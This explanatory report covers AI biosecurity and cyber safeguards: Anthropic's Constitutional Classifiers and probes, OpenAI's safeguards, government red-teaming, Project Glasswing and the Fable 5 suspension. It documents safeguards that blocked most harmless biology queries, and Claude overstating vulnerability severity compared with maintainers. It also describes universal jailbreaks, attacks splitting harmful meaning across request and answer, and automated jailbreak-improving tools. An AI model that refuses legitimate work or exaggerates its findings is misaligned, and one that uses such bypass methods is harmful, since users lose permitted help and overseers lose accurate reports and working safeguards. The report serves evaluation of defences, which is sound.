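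One exercise points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams whose biologist specialised in a relevant field scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed.

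Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did somewhat better in exercises of this type. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also still overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

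Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but is less happy with how Anthropic reached it. He asks what score would have triggered the threshold, which Anthropic has not specified, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the previous model, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red-teaming. It also calculates that people in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, so more compute might have raised the model's score.

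The review's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other risks. When a judgement depends on the opinions of a few experts chosen by the developer, a second group should check it. CAISI's taskforce has the specialists and clearances to do so, but the public would still have to take the outcome on trust unless the result was published.

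### Whether the precaution is worth its cost

Anthropic argues for adding safeguards before it has proof they are needed, because missing safeguards could do far more harm than unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience many people, but Anthropic can loosen them within weeks. Nobody could reverse an epidemic that missing safeguards had contributed to. A company that waited for proof that a model had helped a novice build a weapon might get that proof only from an attack.

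There is also some evidence that people have tried to use AI models to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the report described scientific researchers using Anthropic's models for this purpose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more cautious. It quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored developers turning to leading AI models.

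These cases make malicious intent harder to dismiss, but they do not show how much Claude contributed. They also don't fit the thresholds well. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against attackers without state support, while the people Weber described had government support and presumably some expertise.

Critics of precaution can argue that "we cannot rule it out" will apply to every capable model. Each new model has more biological knowledge than the last, and no experiment could prove that it would never help anyone cause harm. A company that follows this rule will therefore keep adding safeguards and rarely find a reason to remove them. Critics can also point out that the best laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure.

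Much of the burden of biological safeguards falls on legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the model launched in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker fallback model. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that revised rules introduced in August cut these interruptions by about 85% in the company's own testing. The size of that reduction indicates how much harmless work the first version had blocked.

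Independent figures from later in the year still show many refusals of benign questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, regularly gives models 542 questions sorted by risk. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The set includes borderline questions, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals, though a working microbiologist might not.

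The evidence supports the narrow safeguards of 2025 better than the broad ones of June 2026. Blocking sustained help with a weapon does little harm to legitimate users, so even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify it. Blocking most of biology needs a stronger reason. Anthropic only partly had one, because it had judged Mythos 5 to be dangerous in the hands of well-resourced groups but below its own higher threshold.

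Restricting the riskiest work to verified users may offer a better balance. SecureBio has a middle tier for potentially risky topics that it thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This approach suits a hospital or a pharmaceutical company better than a student or a small laboratory that has trouble proving its credentials. It also depends on how well applicants are vetted, because a state weapons programme could apply through a respectable institute.

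## Classifiers against biological misuse, and how governments tested them

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic had published the method that January as Constitutional Classifiers, and a year later it published a design that needs much less compute. Between the two publications, CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions, and one of their findings led Anthropic to restructure the system.

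### From a written list to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the classifier should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an introduction for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. In the underlying research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. They found that listing what is allowed was essential for limiting false positives, presumably because harmless and harmful chemistry share so much vocabulary.

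Anthropic then uses the list to produce training examples. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover each category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. They also have a model invent new attacks, and add harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives.

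This method lets Anthropic respond quickly to a new danger by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. It also does not require a large collection of real conversations with people trying to build weapons. However, the examples cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of or their models generated.

The 2025 design had two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had trained further for the task. The input classifier checked each request before the model answered, looking for forbidden content and for attempts to get the model to disguise its answer so that it would seem innocent on its own.

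The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, because users expect to see the text as it appears. After each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

To train it, the researchers label each whole answer as harmful or harmless and have the classifier predict that label from every partial version of the text. The training process minimises this quantity:

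loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting the label)

The first part preserves the classifier's general language ability, and λ sets the weight of that part. A single high estimate is enough to end an answer, and a later low one cannot undo that. During training, the researchers therefore gradually moved from judging each estimate separately to judging the highest one so far.

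Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection each classifier added, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an early version. About 14% of these attacks succeeded against a model with only refusal training. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

### The results from 2025

The best-known figures from 2025 describe two different systems, and combining them makes the method look better than it was.

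The thousands of hours of red-teaming targeted a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained qualifying answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so the company could hardly have offered it to customers.

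A second version was practical enough to use, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with machine-generated attacks instead of human attackers. The model blocked more than 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computing. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

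In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. The prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort, although the two tests had different questions and participants.

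Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect barrier can protect well against novices, because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant in the first programme got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power).

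This calculation is only a rough guide, since an attacker can try again and a partial answer may still help. It also applies better to beginners than to experts, who can recognise poor answers and replace them with information from other sources.

### The January 2026 design

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. An attacker could arrange a conversation so that its harmful meaning was clear only from the request and the answer together, and neither classifier was good enough at considering both.

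Attacks of this kind often make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker would therefore get less reliable advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's accuracy less.

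The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. It still runs while the model is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. People who tried to break it found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as with the two older classifiers, but it needed about 50% more computing power than they did.

To reduce computation, the researchers used two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one that decides whether to block them. The small classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

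The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. While a model produces each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one family of open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

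A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin in exactly the same way, so applying the whole conversation's label equally to every token would have taught the probe to treat the shared beginning as half harmful. The researchers instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in training in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then barely count, so the probe can rate the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation as harmless with little penalty. A high score in a harmless conversation counts heavily, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms.

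The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then combines their results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs, using results from Cunningham and colleagues. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

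| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with separate classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in computing needed to run the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% in 2025. With so little added computing, a developer has little financial reason to leave any conversation unchecked.

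Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new architecture probably accounts for only a small part of this. A version of the older design that the researchers built for comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two previous designs. The 0.05% also includes everything the system flagged in a month of traffic, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

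Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. The evidence that the probe improved on the two-stage check is weak, because at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only one or two such vulnerabilities.

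These figures have replaced those of 2025, but they come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with classifiers aimed at weapons. They do not apply to Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked almost all biology queries when it launched six months later. The share of queries a classifier blocks depends both on what its developer sets it to block and on how well it works.

Classifiers are only part of Anthropic's protection against biological misuse. In February 2026, with all its measures in place, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

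### OpenAI's safeguards for biology

OpenAI uses a similar combination of measures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model itself to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately. The separate training is meant to make their failures less alike, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other.

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology or chemistry. If it does, a second AI system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the model's response with a list of threats and blocks the response if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while another check is run to determine whether to continue.

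In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's, which looked for biology topics. Checking the topic is simpler, but it sends every innocent biology question on to the next stage, which uses more compute. OpenAI has since added activation monitoring, beginning with the GPT-5.6 models, so its design now has more in common with theirs.

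OpenAI's system also blocks some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, although life science organisations can apply for wider access. Accounts that repeatedly set off the monitors may face stricter settings, human review or a ban. OpenAI's earlier plan, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, said the company might also notify law enforcement in the worst cases.

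SecureBio tested the protected version of GPT-6 Astra on its own biology questions. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused more harmless requests, answering 95.3% of them, down from 99%. These refusal rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio's questions are all about biology and most of Anthropic's traffic is about other things.

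Much of OpenAI's red-teaming is automated. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

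### What CAISI and UK AISI tested

The two governments had been testing Anthropic's safeguards since before the company published its classifiers. In their joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed the effectiveness of its safeguards as well as its biological, cyber and software abilities. (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time.)

The later work lasted much longer. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both bodies evaluated several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before release and continued afterwards. At the busiest times, the testers and Anthropic's engineers were in touch daily.

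Anthropic gave the testers far more than a customer would have:

- models with different amounts of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards
- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use
- internal documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and exactly which requests it prohibited
- the classifiers' scores, available while the testers worked

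Testers can use an unprotected model to see what a complete answer looks like. Without that comparison, a tester who gets past the classifiers may not be able to tell whether the answer is dangerous or only sounds that way. Testers can also develop an attack on a lightly protected model and then adapt it as they add more safeguards.

The documents let testers concentrate on likely weak points. The scores save even more time, because a tester can see whether a small change to a request brought its score closer to the threshold, while an ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked the request. Access to prototypes helps because a company can change a design more easily before customers depend on it.

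The testers found a range of weaknesses, including ways to mislead the classifiers and disguise harmful content. Several were universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some of the problems individually, but one universal jailbreak revealed a flaw that a simple patch would not have removed, so the company "fundamentally" restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of attacks.

The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically. It turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences in September 2025.

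Anthropic did not describe the new structure. The exchange classifier of January 2026 addresses a similar problem, and Cunningham and colleagues thank CAISI, UK AISI and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system. The government findings could plausibly have contributed to the new design, though neither document directly connects the two.

This is a good result for voluntary testing. The testers had enough access to find a deep flaw, and the company made an expensive change instead of a superficial one. But the account comes from Anthropic, which did not report how many universal jailbreaks the testers found, how long each one took, or which of the two governments found it. Anthropic published such figures for its own reward programmes, so secrecy alone does not explain their absence. The testers also found some of the weaknesses only after the models' public release.

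UK AISI had similar access when it worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the full system became substantially stronger during that time. UK AISI's view is slightly better evidence than a company's opinion of its own product, although it still reached the public through OpenAI.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

A working universal jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but it does not show how likely a real attacker is to find the same weakness. Government testers have classifier scores, internal documents and permission to keep trying, while a criminal has none of these and may lose their account. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had a program that graded their answers, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory to find out whether they were right.

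The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so the effort needed to break a safeguard is more informative than whether anyone broke it. The report compares two models released six months apart and says that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. A difference of that size could put an attack beyond the reach of many people. But the figure compares only two models, and the report notes that the strength of safeguards varies between models.

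A failed search is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic's two-stage classifier illustrates. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

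Rewards and grading can also affect what a test finds. In the first programme, participants earned money once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, and Sharma and colleagues considered their answers much less useful than the scores suggested. Such cases make a safeguard look weaker than it is, whereas a grader that failed to recognise harmful answers would make it look stronger.

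Testers need to attack the finished product as well as the classifier. One report in the first programme initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

Even very thorough red-teaming usually doesn't test whether the developer has forbidden the right things. Anthropic's red-teamers worked from eight or ten questions that the company had chosen. A safeguard could block answers to all of them and still allow help with a step that nobody had thought to include. Government specialists in biological weapons may be better placed than a developer to notice such a gap, because they know which steps have delayed real weapons programmes.

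## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected organisations only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. It considered the model too good at breaking into software, and the model's safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other developers built models with similar abilities.

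The model can find security flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, and develop exploits that take advantage of them, and an attacker needs both abilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit development as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card.

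### Who received the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

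Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, including by running simulated attacks on themselves. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. According to hugobowne's summary, classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but blocked nothing.

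On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

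### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. There is no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed.

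In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects by late May, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% of these were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

Far fewer vulnerabilities are known to have been fixed than were reported. Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, quoted Anthropic's count for 22 May, when 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported to 281 projects and the company knew of 97 that had been fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported vulnerabilities and 629 fixes. These later figures include vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

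The gap is partly because many reports were recent. But even if all 629 fixes belonged to the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of that group in over five months. Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. It acknowledges that maintainers, often volunteers, are overloaded. Some asked it to send reports more slowly.

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings with the totals on its dashboard. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Among findings with severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3%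 that way. At least 18 of the flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Because of these discrepancies, the number of confirmed fixes is a better measure of the programme than the number of findings, especially when Claude has supplied the severity ratings. The discoveries may still be useful, and Garrity calls such tools very valuable.

### How capable the model was

Anthropic supported its claims with examples of flaws that had survived years of scrutiny. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

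UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports independent tests of the model. In exercises that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

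The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence as of 11 June. It combines the results of about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to develop exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

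Other comparisons had found the two companies' models equally capable. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), for instance, reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI thinks some earlier comparisons with GPT-5.5 were misleading because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On newer and harder tests, the version that partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

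It is harder to tell how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But they were searching much harder, with the help of Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, which was of low severity.

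Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Garrity's comparison casts some doubt on Mythos Preview's judgement of severity, though the model could exaggerate and still be more accurate than its predecessors. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that the model finds vulnerabilities better than others do. The evidence Epoch AI collected doesn't settle that point, but it does contradict the broader suspicion that the model's hacking ability was mostly publicity.

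### Checking the person instead of the request

A classifier works only from the text of a conversation, which in cybersecurity often isn't enough to tell a defender from an attacker. Under vetted access, the developer checks who the user is and what they plan to do, loosens the safeguards for them, and monitors how they use the model.

Project Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had picked. On 6 October 2026 the company moved its members into an expanded scheme to which others can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

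| Tier | Intended users | Examples of permitted work | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission | Staging attacks, developing exploits | 75 |
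| Specialized Access | Teams testing systems such as power grids or flight software | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, and those applying for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, employs two certified testers and has evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

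Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and serving customers requires a separate application. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Anthropic generally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Some classifiers stay on and may still block legitimate requests from approved users.

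Vetting has different weaknesses from a classifier. An outsider who wants to misuse a public model has to find a jailbreak, but a dishonest employee of an approved firm already has access to a model with looser safeguards, as does anyone who steals an employee's login. The programme therefore has many rules about passwords, keys and devices. Monitoring may also detect an attack only after it has begun.

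### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI had started vetting users two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the vetting scheme on 5 February, along with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while organisations had a limited partnership arrangement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

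In April OpenAI added further tiers and gave users in the highest one GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's attempt to make its tools widely available to defenders with Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview on 7 May. It continued to block activities such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems without permission, even for verified defenders, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

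With its application process and graded tiers, Anthropic's October scheme is much closer to OpenAI's than Project Glasswing was in April.

OpenAI relies even more on vetting for its biology models. It launched GPT-Rosalind, its life science model, on 16 April for selected customers including Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the version released in June, describes vetting as the primary safeguard. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use classifiers to block its answers in real time. But it trained the model to refuse malicious requests for help with weapons, and it monitors use and can revoke access.

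On tests of risky biology, the model scored higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at finding errors in laboratory procedures (53.3% to 44.1%) but slightly lower at virology troubleshooting (51.2% to 53.7%). For much of this work, which questions the model will answer probably matters more than these differences in score.

OpenAI later divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, with stricter monitoring for the less capable one. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that academic laboratories can apply through a special plan, but only if they belong to American universities.

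### A short head start for a chosen few

The best argument for holding back Mythos Preview is that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla's 271 fixes are a good example. A company that controls its own code can find a flaw, repair it and release an update without waiting for anyone else. Because so many people use the same browsers, operating systems and cloud services, helping a few large suppliers can protect many others.

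But the head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber a month after Mythos Preview, though only to vetted users. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, described the model's safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that they might divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic had apparently decided it could release a model with strong safeguards before making them precise. Existing partners received Mythos 5, the less restricted version,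 but the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend it three days later.

Two months was enough time for a large software company to make many repairs, but not for most open-source projects. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source developers, in the form of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). More credits would be of limited help, because a maintainer still has to check and release each repair that a model drafts.

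The restriction also let Anthropic, a private company, decide who got protection first. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying it for access. Choosing suppliers whose failure could affect 100 million people is a reasonable rule. However, some of the chosen companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and probably gained an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

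A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, but nobody in the programme was checking software written only for that hospital. The hospital also has to install each update promptly, because attackers can study a published fix to learn about the original flaw. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times the number that had it.

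Foreign governments had a further reason to worry. If the Financial Times report is right, Europe's cybersecurity agency was among the organisations that waited until June, although European countries run much of the same software as the United States. The October scheme has made access easier for ordinary defenders, with a two-day target for decisions on the lowest tier. But American officials help review applications for the highest tier, so a foreign power company that wants to test its grid with the fewest restrictions may need the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's.

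In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. It could publish its selection criteria and hear appeals from organisations that were turned down. It would still have to act quickly, because if a decision took six months, the head start could easily be over by then.

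## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both off for everyone. They returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added a stricter classifier and made several promises to the government.

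### From launch to return

According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

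On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat" it did not describe. Anthropic kept them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

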